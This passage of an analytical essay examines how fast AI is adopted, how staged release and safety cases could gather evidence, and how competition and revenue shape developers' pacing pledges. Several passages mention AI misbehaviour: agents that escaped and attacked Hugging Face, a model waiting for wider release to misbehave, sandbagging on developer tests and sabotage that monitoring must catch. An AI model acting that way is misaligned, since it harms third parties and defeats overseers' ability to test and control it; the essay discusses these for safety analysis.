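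Other programmers had the same experience. In *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, the computer scientist Cal Newport surveyed more than 300 of them, and most said they had moved from writing code to instructing agents. One guessed that a week's task now took him two days. People with strong feelings about AI may be more likely to answer such a survey, and programmers are not always good judges of their own speed, but these problems probably don't explain a change this widespread.

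In the original essay, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that better general methods don't remove the work of building a product. They pointed out that social media companies still need something like a million lines of hand-written code around the model that recommends posts. The critique *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) replies that AI now writes much of that kind of code, including about 90% of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The objection is fair, because if models can write the software that turns models into products, the second stage in the chain will speed up along with the first.

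Narayanan and Kapoor responded to the spread of coding agents in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, published in AI as Normal Technology in June 2026. They accept that adoption among software engineers has been exceptionally rapid, but argue that it still hasn't caused the mass layoffs that others said would follow once AI became good enough, and that jobs in more heavily regulated fields should be safer still. This defends their forecast about employment, but the speed of adoption is a separate question, and programmers adopted AI faster than the comparison with electricity would suggest.

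The normal-technology argument can explain part of this. Programmers can run code in a test environment and throw it away if it fails, so coding is closer to chess than to driving. The argument works less well for the software Karpathy had in mind, where a mistake can leak millions of records. If high stakes alone were enough to slow adoption, companies should have held back there. Some probably did, and others may be checking every line, but many programmers seem to have switched before anyone could have gathered much evidence about rare failures.

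### Everyone else

Adoption across American business looks slower. The share of firms that told the Census Bureau they use AI rose from 18% in November 2025 to 22% in July 2026, according to the figures behind the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). If the share kept rising by four percentage points every eight months, it would reach half of all firms in early 2031. The measure is rough, because most firms are small, a hairdresser counts as much as a bank, and a firm can say yes when it uses AI for one minor task.

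Large companies are moving faster. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that 40% of firms with annual revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. Factories that installed electric equipment gained little until they were rearranged around it, and firms may likewise not have reorganized their work around agents yet. It's also possible that many of the agents weren't worth the money, and the survey data aren't enough to determine which explanation is right.

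Hyperdimensional's *Among the Agents*, written by an enthusiast, makes the same observation. He had used the coding agents of early 2026 to automate invoices, replicate research papers and track state legislation, and thought they met some definitions of artificial general intelligence. Yet he wrote that the world was "mostly unchanged", because people still had to work out what to do with the agents.

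Prospect reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital group, used more than 250 AI models, mostly in radiology. It also employed 55% more radiologists than in 2016, when the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which 12% of doctors had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. Those figures are older than any of the models in use now, so they give a starting point for medicine but don't measure how fast it has moved since.

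How fast AI seems to be spreading depends on what is measured and what it is compared with. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay discussed an August 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults used generative AI, twice the share that had taken up personal computers at a similar stage. But most used it so seldom that it covered only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours, and a computer cost far more than a free chatbot, so they thought AI might be spreading more slowly than personal computers had. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that smartphones and search engines would be a better comparison, and that surveys of individuals miss the AI that companies build into their own systems. It grants that institutions absorb new technology slowly, and that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong about the job market of 2035. But it argues that the slowness of institutions proves little about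 what AI will eventually do.

A developer can quickly increase the use of an AI feature by changing a default setting. To show that access is different from use, Narayanan and Kapoor note that almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. Use then rose dramatically when OpenAI had GPT-5 pick the thinking model automatically for questions that seemed to need it, and hundreds of millions of people didn't have to change their habits. When a developer can do that, and when office software adds an AI agent through an update, the slow human decision that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument relies on may never take place.

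Narayanan and Kapoor have not shortened their forecast. In a 2026 interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan again said that AI's effects would take decades, not months or years. He and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that neither a disappointing release nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about their thesis, since it concerns what happens after the release. Their position is consistent, but it leaves adoption figures as the main test, and so far the figures for programming and for the rest of the economy support different conclusions.

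They do say that AI that can improve itself would make them more likely to be wrong. They think such AI would still be limited by the outside world, for example by the time a clinical trial takes. Their own work suggests that it is some way off. In *At a glance*, Narayanan and Kapoor list an August 2026 essay arguing that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. In the two case studies behind it, agents did all the engineering on unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had posed the questions rejected both results. Two cases are very few, and the agents ran mainly on Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had replaced by the time the essay came out. Three months later, OpenAI put GPT-6.2 Astra at its High level for AI self-improvement.

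## How long would a model release take if each step needed evidence from the last?

An AI developer could adopt Waymo's rule that exposure grows only after the last step has produced enough evidence, without taking fifteen years to release a language model. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* says Waymo will enter new environments and "proceed when these methodologies support a determination of readiness". The rule sets no dates, so the time it takes depends on how fast evidence comes in and how much of it the developer wants.

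### A worked example

The inputs here are assumptions that keep the arithmetic easy, and they don't describe any real model.

A developer releases a model to one million people, who each hold five conversations a week with it. It decides what counts as a serious harm, watches for T weeks, and sees none. By the n = 3/p rule that Kalra and Paddock applied to deaths per mile, it can be 95% confident that the harm rate per conversation is no higher than

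3 / (5 million × T)

The developer now wants g times as many users, who will hold 5 million × g conversations a week. Multiplying the two gives the most harms it should expect per week in the next stage, which is 3g/T. If it will tolerate at most k expected harms a week, it has to wait until 3g/T has fallen to k:

T = 3g / k weeks

The number of users cancels out, so the tenth step takes as long as the first. With k = 1, doubling the number of users takes 6 weeks and increasing it tenfold takes 30. ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users are 1,200 times the starting group, or a little over ten doublings. For a partial step, the table counts a proportional share of the time.

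| Expected harms tolerated (k) | One doubling | One tenfold step | 1.2 billion users, by doublings | 1.2 billion users, by tenfold steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 a week | 4 days | 3 weeks | 6 weeks | 9 weeks |
| 1 a week | 6 weeks | 30 weeks | 61 weeks | 92 weeks |
| 1 in 10 weeks | 60 weeks | 300 weeks | 12 years | 18 years |
| 1 in 100 weeks | 12 years | 57 years | 118 years | 177 years |

Doublings are faster than tenfold steps because more of the waiting happens with a large group of users, who produce more evidence. The total time falls further if the developer keeps counting the clean weeks from earlier stages. When k = 1, each doubling after the first then takes three weeks, and the model reaches everyone in about 34 weeks.

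So the rule doesn't imply that a release would take fifteen years. The first million users hold five million conversations a week, more than the number of miles Waymo's whole fleet drives in the same time. At that rate, 1.2 billion users would hold 275 million conversations in less than eight hours. Waymo didn't reach 275 million driverless miles until the summer of 2026. Heavy use produces evidence very quickly, although a conversation isn't equivalent to a mile.

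The answer depends almost entirely on k, though, so someone could choose k to get the answer they wanted. A release would take fifteen years if we tolerated one harm every ten weeks, but only six weeks if we tolerated ten a week. Ten a week might be a strict limit for bad advice that costs people money, but it would be far too lax for help with a biological weapon. Waiting and counting can't work for harms that people wouldn't accept even once in two years, as the bottom row shows.

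### Who chooses the limit?

A limit on the total number of harms is stricter than Waymo's own test, which compares its crash rate with that of human drivers. At their present mileage, Waymo's cars have two or three injury crashes a week, so the company would fail a limit of one. It passes its own test because human drivers would have about 15 over the same distance. Waymo therefore doesn't have to become safer as it grows, whereas the developer in the example has to show a harm rate 1,200 times lower by the end than at the start.

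If the developer limited the rate of harm instead, it could open the model to everyone as soon as the first group had produced enough clean conversations. That would be reasonable where the model replaces something already doing harm at a known rate, as a robotaxi replaces a human driver. For most uses of a language model, nobody has measured how often people cause harm doing the same task, and some uses, such as running thousands of agents at once, may have no human equivalent.

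In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents rather than leaving it to each manufacturer, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out. AI developers set their own thresholds, mostly based on what a model can do rather than how often it does harm. According to the paper, they apply these thresholds in different ways and often leave out a safety margin for errors in testing.

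With doublings and k = 1, even a model with a true harm rate one-tenth of the maximum allowed at full scale would have only about a 55% chance of reaching 1.2 billion users without a single harm. One harm needn't end the release, but under Kalra and Paddock's formula it makes the wait for that stage about 58% longer.

In *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022) use a harsher model of how a company might enlarge a fleet of autonomous vehicles. In their model, a single mishap wipes out the confidence the fleet has built up. They defend this for early operation, because a serious accident in the first 100,000 kilometres would be alarming if the target were fewer than one per 100 million kilometres.

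A developer that sees a harm will want to fix it, and the fix changes the model. Bishop and colleagues warn that repairs to a machine-learning system may make its failure rate go up and down without clear improvement. After a fix or an ordinary new release, the developer has to decide how much of the old evidence still applies.

### Does the old model's record count for the new one?

OpenAI and Anthropic each release a strong new model about every six to eight weeks. If no evidence carried over from one model to the next, and the limit were one expected harm a week, each model would double only once, from one million users to two million, before its successor arrived and started again from one million. If all the evidence carried over, the successor could go to everyone on its first day. Current practice is much closer to full carry-over, as the 34-day rollout of GPT-6 shows.

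Bishop and colleagues accept evidence from an earlier version if somebody can show convincingly that the changes don't reduce safety. This is difficult to show, but if it's true, the new version is at least as safe as the earlier version's record suggests, and any error is on the cautious side.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, worked out how much old evidence is worth when the assessor is only fairly sure that nothing has got worse. They kept the same car and city but changed the season from winter to summer. Their assessor was 90% sure that summer was no more dangerous, because dangerous situations made up 9% of summer driving and 14% of winter driving. They drew the most pessimistic conclusion compatible with the assessor's beliefs.

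In their example, 1,000 winter traffic scenarios without a failure raised confidence about as much as 120 summer ones. After 200 clean scenarios in summer, the assessor could be 84.4% confident that the failure rate was below one in 1,000. Adding the 1,000 from winter raised this to 89.9%. Further winter driving would have added little, because the assessor's starting beliefs limited how much winter evidence could raise confidence. The eight-to-one ratio comes from the numbers they chose, but the limit matters for AI too. If people are unsure whether a new model is as safe as the old one, a few billion more harmless conversations with the old one won't resolve that doubt.

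Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave the question of software changes for future work, but Waymo has to address it now because it updates its software regularly. According to Favarò and colleagues, Waymo's reviewers combine tests of the new version with road data from earlier versions that "remain behaviorally relevant". How far they rely on the old data depends partly on how much the software has changed. They also check for regressions, where the new version does something worse than its predecessors.

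After approval, Waymo releases the new version gradually, on a schedule set beforehand for each part of the fleet and each city, and limits how many miles the cars may drive. It monitors the cars more closely at the start to check whether the software performs as the reviewers predicted. A single event has been enough to block or restrict a deployment.

So Waymo never has to base the decision on the old software's record alone. It also carries evidence from one review to the next by checking its predictions against what happens on the road. If past forecasts were accurate, that is some reason to trust the next one, even though the software is different. An AI developer could build the same kind of record by publishing an expected harm rate before each release and comparing it with the outcome.

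Direct carry-over of evidence is weaker for a new model than for a driving update, because a more capable model can do harm that its predecessor couldn't. A model that can't find unknown flaws in well-protected systems will have a perfect record of not attacking them, but that record is no evidence about a successor that can find them, such as GPT-6 Astra. Old evidence is more useful where ability has hardly changed, for example on how often the model gives a wrong dose of a common medicine. A developer could therefore let a new model take over its predecessor's ordinary work quickly, but introduce its new capabilities at a small scale first. Trusted-access programmes for cybersecurity already do something like this.

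### Harms that never enter the count

The calculation assumes that the developer sees every harm in time. A man who takes bad medical advice from a chatbot may never find out why he got worse, and if he does, he may not tell the company. Crashes are easier to count because they leave a damaged car. If the developer notices only one harm in ten, it needs ten times as many clean conversations to support the same conclusion, which turns the 61 weeks into nearly twelve years. The developer also can't easily estimate what share of harms it is missing.

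Other harms take time to appear. A programmer might accept faulty code from a model in March, and a thief might exploit it in November. If harms take eight weeks to appear, every stage needs eight extra weeks at the end. Slightly more than ten doublings would then take 143 weeks at k = 1, and tenfold steps would take 117 weeks. The delay therefore makes fewer, larger steps faster, but each step exposes many more people to harms the developer hasn't yet seen.

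Malicious users create a different problem for the calculation. The rule works only if the next group of users resembles the last one, for the same reason that summer driving is poor evidence about winter driving. The first million users may be paying customers or people the developer has checked. Criminals may join later, or learn from each other which requests get past the filters, so the rate of harm can jump even if the model doesn't change.

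Conversations also differ in length. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. The model failed in ways that the tests before deployment had missed, partly because a longer run gives a model more chances to do something nobody wanted. OpenAI paused access, made new tests from the failures, and began monitoring whole runs before restoring limited access. It concluded that tests should match the length of real tasks. A month of five-minute chats without problems is therefore poor evidence of how the same model will behave when it works alone overnight.

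This is a good example of the rule in practice, since OpenAI acted on evidence from a small stage. But a small stage doesn't protect people outside it if the model escapes, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face attack.

Staged release helps with models that can tell when they are being tested, because the first million users make real requests much like those of the next million. But a model with access to the news might detect that its release was still limited. If it meant to misbehave, it could wait for the wider release, and no number of weeks without incident would reveal that.

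Developers can learn more from each conversation than whether the model gave a dangerous answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured how likely each request was to produce a dangerous answer, even if it hadn't produced one yet. A request for instructions for making chlorine gas might fail 999 times and work on the next try. The researchers took the ten riskiest requests in a small sample and extended the trend to larger numbers of requests. They used 900 requests to forecast the risk of the riskiest request among 90,000, and came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86% of their tests on misuse.

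That is impressive for a hundredfold extrapolation, and the method resembles Waymo's use of near misses to forecast collisions. But in the worked example, a factor of ten is the difference between 6 weeks and 61. Jones and colleagues also assumed that requests after release would resemble those in the sample and that attackers wouldn't adapt, so their method has some of the same weaknesses as counting.

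### Arguing instead of waiting

Counting can't justify the first stage, because nobody has used the model yet. *SCSC Talk* (2022), the abstract of a lecture on autonomous vehicles, objects more broadly that a company exposes other people on the road to undue risk if it expands testing just because nothing has gone wrong so far. It argues that phased release of updates has the same problem, and suggests building up the safety case step by step instead of the mileage.

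A safety case for a frontier model is an argument rather than a count, so it could rest on facts that don't take long to gather. If good tests show that a model can't do an essential step in making a weapon, the developer doesn't need 118 years of incident-free use before releasing it. Ziosi and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had begun using such arguments for some specific risks by 2025. Other proposals go further by having the developer argue that the probability of the model causing a catastrophe during a set period is below an acceptable level.

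The argument is harder to make once the model is capable. In 2024 Anthropic sketched safety cases for an imaginary model that might be able to cause a catastrophe and might be deliberately doing badly in its developers' tests. Test scores alone can't show that such a model is safe, so the developers would need other grounds for confidence, such as monitoring that would catch sabotage even if the model tried to hide it. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) tries to rebuild earlier sketches of this kind with methods from older safety-critical industries, using deception and weapons of mass destruction as its test case.

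Those industries differ on how far argument can replace statistical evidence. Aviation rules require the probability of a catastrophic failure to be at most one in a billion per flight hour, which no practical amount of testing could demonstrate. Bishop and colleagues explain that Western regulators therefore accept evidence that the makers followed good practice, rather than asking for statistical proof about design faults in software. Britain's nuclear regulator wants both evidence of good production and independent checks, including statistical testing. Bishop and colleagues find the British approach more realistic, but note that it usually applies to systems with other layers of protection.

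Ziosi and colleagues doubt that safety cases suit frontier AI at all. Engineers designed safety cases for mature systems, and the method works less well when the risks are numerous or hard to define. A safety case can't rule out a danger that nobody has thought of, so a persuasive one may give people a false sense of safety. This is a serious objection to using a safety case by itself. Counting harmless use partly addresses it, because doing so can reveal a danger nobody predicted, as long as that danger is visible and fairly common.

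Bishop and colleagues built a model of how a safety case and a record of use without mishaps might work together. Before anyone uses a system, the safety case provides confidence that it has no dangerous faults, and use without mishaps then extends that confidence to larger amounts of use. To be 95% confident of no mishap over twice as much use as the system has already had, an assessor needs to start out 88% confident that it has no dangerous faults. For ten times as much use the figure is 93%, and for a hundred times it is about 95%, so nearly all the confidence has to come from the safety case.

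They would not expect anyone to be that sure that a complex machine-learning system is free of faults. They suggest estimating how likely it is that the system's failure rate is below some very low level instead. The assessor still has to put a number on that likelihood, but Ziosi and colleagues found little guidance on how to turn test results into a safety case for a frontier model, let alone on how confident anyone should be in it.

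## Can a company keep this pace when its rivals do not?

A developer that releases its models in slow steps has to stay in business while its rivals move faster. Waymo managed this, and three well-funded competitors that promised to move quickly have since given up.

| Company | Money | Promise | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Reportedly $2.5 billion, 2015–2020 | Driverless taxis in 13 cities by 2022, in an internal plan | Handed its programme to Aurora, another developer, in December 2020 |
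| Argo AI | About $3.6 billion in commitments from Ford and Volkswagen | Driverless Fords for ride-hailing by 2021 | Closed in October 2022 |
| Cruise | More than $10 billion from General Motors | Public service in San Francisco in 2019, and $50 billion a year in revenue by 2030 | General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024 |

Uber's self-driving programme never regained its old pace after its test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, but money also mattered. Uber was losing billions of dollars a year, and the pandemic sharply reduced demand for its ordinary rides. While cutting costs, it handed the self-driving unit to Aurora and invested $400 million in that company as part of the deal.

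Argo, which had no scandal like Cruise's, ran out of funding because it couldn't attract new investors. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, concluded that profitable driverless cars at any scale were a long way off, and that Ford should spend its money on driver assistance.

Cruise is harder to classify. It lost its permit in October 2023 because it had moved too fast and withheld the footage. General Motors kept funding it for another year, then stopped, citing growing competition and the time and money that expansion would take. Cruise might have kept General Motors' support if it had kept its permit.

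### Do markets reward safety?

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor compare Waymo with Cruise, Tesla and Uber and find that the safer companies did better in the market. They think safety caused the success. When a car hits someone, people can usually work out whose car it was, and the company's reputation suffers at once. They contrast this with social media, where researchers still dispute what harm recommendation algorithms do, so no company bears the consequences, and TikTok's success pushed its competitors to rely on such algorithms more heavily.

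Argo weakens the pattern because it failed without a comparable safety scandal. Tesla, which Narayanan and Kapoor count among the aggressive companies, is still competing. With only one clear winner, it's also impossible to separate the effect of Waymo's caution from that of Alphabet's money.

They may also give the market too much credit. They say regulation played a "small but helpful" role, yet they think Cruise fell behind largely because it lost its licence. After the accident, officials took Cruise's cars off the road before passengers had much chance to decide whether to keep using them.

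Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble transport in this respect and others to resemble social media. OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was more like a car crash, because it had a known victim and OpenAI traced it to its own agents. This visible, traceable harm does not seem to have hurt OpenAI's business. According to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026), OpenAI told investors in October that its growth had accelerated since it launched GPT-6 Astra, and that revenue was running at $50 billion a year.

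Customers may have had little reason to leave, since they were buying help with programming or office work and the attack hadn't harmed them. OpenAI also had no operating permit for an official to revoke. It might have grown even faster without the incident, but the damage to its reputation evidently mattered less to customers than a better model.

Governments can still take a model off the market. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce put export restrictions on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both for all customers to be sure of complying, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The department later lifted the restrictions and Anthropic restored the models. A company can't plan for an intervention like that the way Cruise could have planned to keep its permit, because nobody had told developers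 what they had to do to stay on the market.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models how competition might affect safety. In the model, n teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability c, which is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to μ, and chooses a level of safety s from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution).

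Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. If the winner chose safety s, the chance of disaster is 1 − s. Each team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, so all of them choose the same s. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount d raises its chance of winning by d/μ, and gains e × s whenever it wins in a rival's place. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases the cut makes disaster more likely by d. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

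e × s / μ = 1 / n, so s = μ / (n × e)

If this value is greater than 1, every team takes full precautions. Adding teams or increasing the enmity between them reduces safety, while a larger μ increases it because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

When every team knows the others' capabilities, only the two strongest teams matter. Let Δ be the capability gap between them and e the level of enmity. If the leader wins with safety level s, the second team values the result at s(1 − e). To win instead, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. It gains by doing so if s − Δ is more than s(1 − e), which means s is more than Δ/e. The leader can therefore choose a safety level of at most Δ/e without giving the second team a reason to undercut it. At full enmity (e = 1), that limit equals the leader's capability lead.

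The table gives the chance of disaster when μ = 1. At that value, the strongest possible team taking every precaution only ties with the weakest possible team taking none.

| Enmity (e) | What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% |
| 1 | Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% |
| 0.5 | Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| 0.5 | Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

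In this model, knowing how close rivals are increases the risk, which surprised Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. A team that knows it has a close rival takes fewer precautions to stay ahead, whereas a team that doesn't know may be more careful. These percentages illustrate the mechanism and aren't estimates of the risk from any real AI.

### How well does the model fit AI?

The AI industry fits some of the assumptions well. It has several strong teams, which can judge one another's capabilities from releases and public tests. Their leads usually last only weeks.

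A rival's release can change a company's plans quickly. After Google released Gemini 3 in late 2025, Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI. Asianet Newsable's *Why Anthropic’s IPO Might Just Be Juicier Than OpenAI’s* lists the projects that OpenAI put aside to improve ChatGPT, including advertising, shopping tools and health agents. None of these was safety work, so OpenAI responded to the pressure by putting other products aside, which teams in the model can't do.

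The model's assumption of a single winner fits frontier AI less well. The lead has changed hands many times without ending the race, and customers buy from several developers at once. But companies may believe the next stage will be different. Anthropic's plan depends on AI that helps build its own successors, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company as telling investors that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. If developers think a lasting victory is close, they may behave as the model predicts even if they are wrong.

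Enmity is hard to measure. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they feared it wasn't developing AI safely, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). But Google and Amazon, which compete with Anthropic, also own shares in it, supply its computing power and resell its models, so they would profit if Anthropic won. Anthropic is also a large customer of Musk's data centres. These financial ties should lower enmity (e), at least among shareholders.

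In the model, teams also choose only once and can't make agreements. Real companies choose again with every release and can see what the others did last time. If outside inspectors could verify that a rival had paused, more knowledge might make the race safer. The model doesn't cover this case, because its teams learn only about one another's capabilities.

Safety doesn't have to slow a developer as directly as the model assumes, either. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) considers one laboratory that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. The laboratory starts with shares of 50%, 5% and 45%, which Gan assumes carry a 75% chance of catastrophe. Moving computing power from customers to safety work, mostly early on, lowers the chance to 51% without delaying any new capability. If the chance starts at 25%, it falls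 to 14%.

The size of these reductions depends on assumptions about how well safety research works, and nobody can yet check those assumptions. Gan's laboratory also has no real competitor, only a 12-month limit on delay in place of one, so customers who get less service don't take their business elsewhere.

Anthropic's customers may also use too little computing power to free up enough for the extra safety work. Gan calculates from the company's accounts that at most 27% of its spending on computing in the first half of 2026 went to serving paying customers. The other 73% includes free users, internal use and some safety work, but if most of it went to capability research, it would be better, in Gan's model, to take the computing power from that research. This would slow the company down, though perhaps not by much, since in the baseline case the best rule that cut research as well as customer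 use delayed no milestone by more than about two weeks.

### What would a quarter's delay cost?

Anthropic's registration statement of October 2026, the document an American company files before selling shares to the public, makes it possible to estimate roughly what would have happened if every model since autumn 2025 had come out three months later. The estimate assumes that revenue would have followed the same curve three months behind.

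| Quarter | Actual revenue | Revenue with a quarter's delay |
|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | $2.0 billion | $1.4 billion |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | $2.0 billion |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | $4.7 billion |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | $11.6 billion |
| Total | $35.3 billion | $19.7 billion |

The $1.4 billion in revenue for July to September 2025 comes from HeadTopics' *Anthropic raises $81.3 billion in record IPO*. Subtracting revenue for the first nine months of 2025 from the annual total in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) leaves about $2.0 billion for the last quarter. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s quarterly revenue passed $11.5bn, up more than 14-fold* gives the figure for the first quarter of 2026. The second-quarter figure comes from Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026), which quotes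 the registration statement, and the third-quarter figure from Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026).

The delay would have cost $15.6 billion, or 44% of the year's revenue. This is the latest quarter's revenue minus that of the same quarter a year earlier, because the quarters in between cancel out. Spread over 13 weeks, the loss is about $1.2 billion a week, more than seven times what Google spent on its self-driving project in an average year up to 2015.

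Anthropic could afford the loss once. It had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, more than eight times that amount, and its share sale has since brought in much more.

But a slower company would save little on costs. Since late 2025, Anthropic has committed to paying at least $417 billion for chips and servers, nearly 13 years of revenue at its early 2026 pace, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Its customers mostly pay for what they use. Slower growth could therefore leave it short of cash and at risk of default, as NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* explains. In the third quarter, its adjusted operating profit was a little under $2 billion, a margin of about 11%. The delay would have removed $5.4 billion of revenue from that quarter and, if costs had stayed the same, turned the profit into a large loss.

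The calculation assumes that customers would have waited, which would be reasonable if every developer had paused for the same three months. A developer that paused alone could lose much more. Yeni Şafak reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter came from models less than six months old. That shows how quickly customers move to new models, though Anthropic wouldn't have lost all of that revenue without them, because some customers would have kept using an older Claude model.

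Customers can also move to other companies. Two customers without long contracts supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's 2025 revenue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). In April 2026 Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time, according to data from the payments company Ramp reported in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). OpenAI could presumably win those customers back.

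Cheaper models are also close behind. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Moonshot, a Chinese company, charges half as much for Kimi K3.1 Pro as Anthropic does for Claude Opus 5.5. A developer that held back its best model for three months would lose most of the time in which it could charge a premium.

### From a pledge to a proposal

Anthropic once promised to pause development if it couldn't keep its models adequately safe. It removed that promise on February 24, 2026, the same month it raised $30 billion, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it no longer made sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead".

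According to the newsletter Memorandum, Anthropic's new policy is to consider a pause only if it is leading the field and the risk of catastrophe is material. This is close to what the race model predicts, since only the leader can take extra precautions without giving up its chance of winning. But if every company is cautious only when it leads, the companies behind have no reason to slow down, and they are why the leader's margin is so small. Memorandum objects that everyone in an arms race can use Kaplan's argument, which is true, but he could still be right about what would happen if Anthropic stopped alone.

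TechTrenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* recounts that in June Anthropic proposed slowing down if its frontier competitors verifiably did the same. A month later, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies made a similar case in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They described "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and asked the US government to support international work on ways of pacing automated AI research. The signatories include Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

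Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier" on September 12. In 2023 he had seen little point in a slowdown, because models then couldn't act coherently on their own or carry out serious cyberattacks. He argued that there was now much more evidence of what models could do and how they failed. Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes* summarises his central claim that an extra year or two before AI reaches "critical levels" could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time for safety work.

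He committed Anthropic to only one part of his plan, admitting outside evaluators. They would get desks, badges and company laptops, with access mostly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. He left the slowdown itself to coordination among companies and governments. Such evaluators could eventually make a joint pause easier by giving each company some assurance that the others were keeping to it.

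*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within a nine-hour span. Altman agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Musk wrote "Dario is right" and pointed to his own proposal that competitors examine one another's models before release. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, linked the essay to his plan for an industry body that would test models and might one day coordinate a slowdown.

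None of them set a date or a speed. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* pointed out in September that no company had named a model it would delay under the plan. Vance, the US vice president, thought the requests for regulation looked like "a bit of a Trojan horse".

Ten days after the essay, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5. Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* reports the company's explanation that the brake was meant for future models able to fully automate AI research, not for current ones. Amodei's argument allows for that distinction, but it also lets a company keep releasing models for as long as the company judges that the dangerous stage hasn't arrived, a judgement in which it has a financial interest. The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations on AI, suspected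 that some of the warnings might be marketing, as both companies were nearing stock market listings.

OpenAI paused training of its latest models during August and September, and on September 28 news broke that it had stopped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results in safety tests. This shows that a leading developer can miss a release despite competitive pressure. But any careful manufacturer would hold back a product that failed its tests, so it doesn't show that a developer would slow the release of a model that passed.

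### Did restraint cost them anything?

OpenAI seems to have lost little. Customers waited less than three weeks longer than usual for GPT-6.2 Astra, and they could use GPT-6 in the meantime. In October OpenAI expected its revenue to rise from $50 billion a year to $70 billion by the end of 2026, and it was reportedly seeking new investment at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. These figures come from a company trying to raise money and from unnamed sources, so they are less reliable than audited accounts.

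OpenAI may also have put itself at a disadvantage by delaying its share sale. Altman called going public in 2026 "ill-advised" because of safety concerns, and the company put off the sale until at least 2027. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s First-Mover IPO Edge Set to Widen Lead Over OpenAI* (2026) had argued in June that whichever of the two companies listed first would gain an advantage in buying chips, building data centres and hiring, and Anthropic listed first. Safety wasn't necessarily OpenAI's only motive, since waiting also let it see how investors received its rival.

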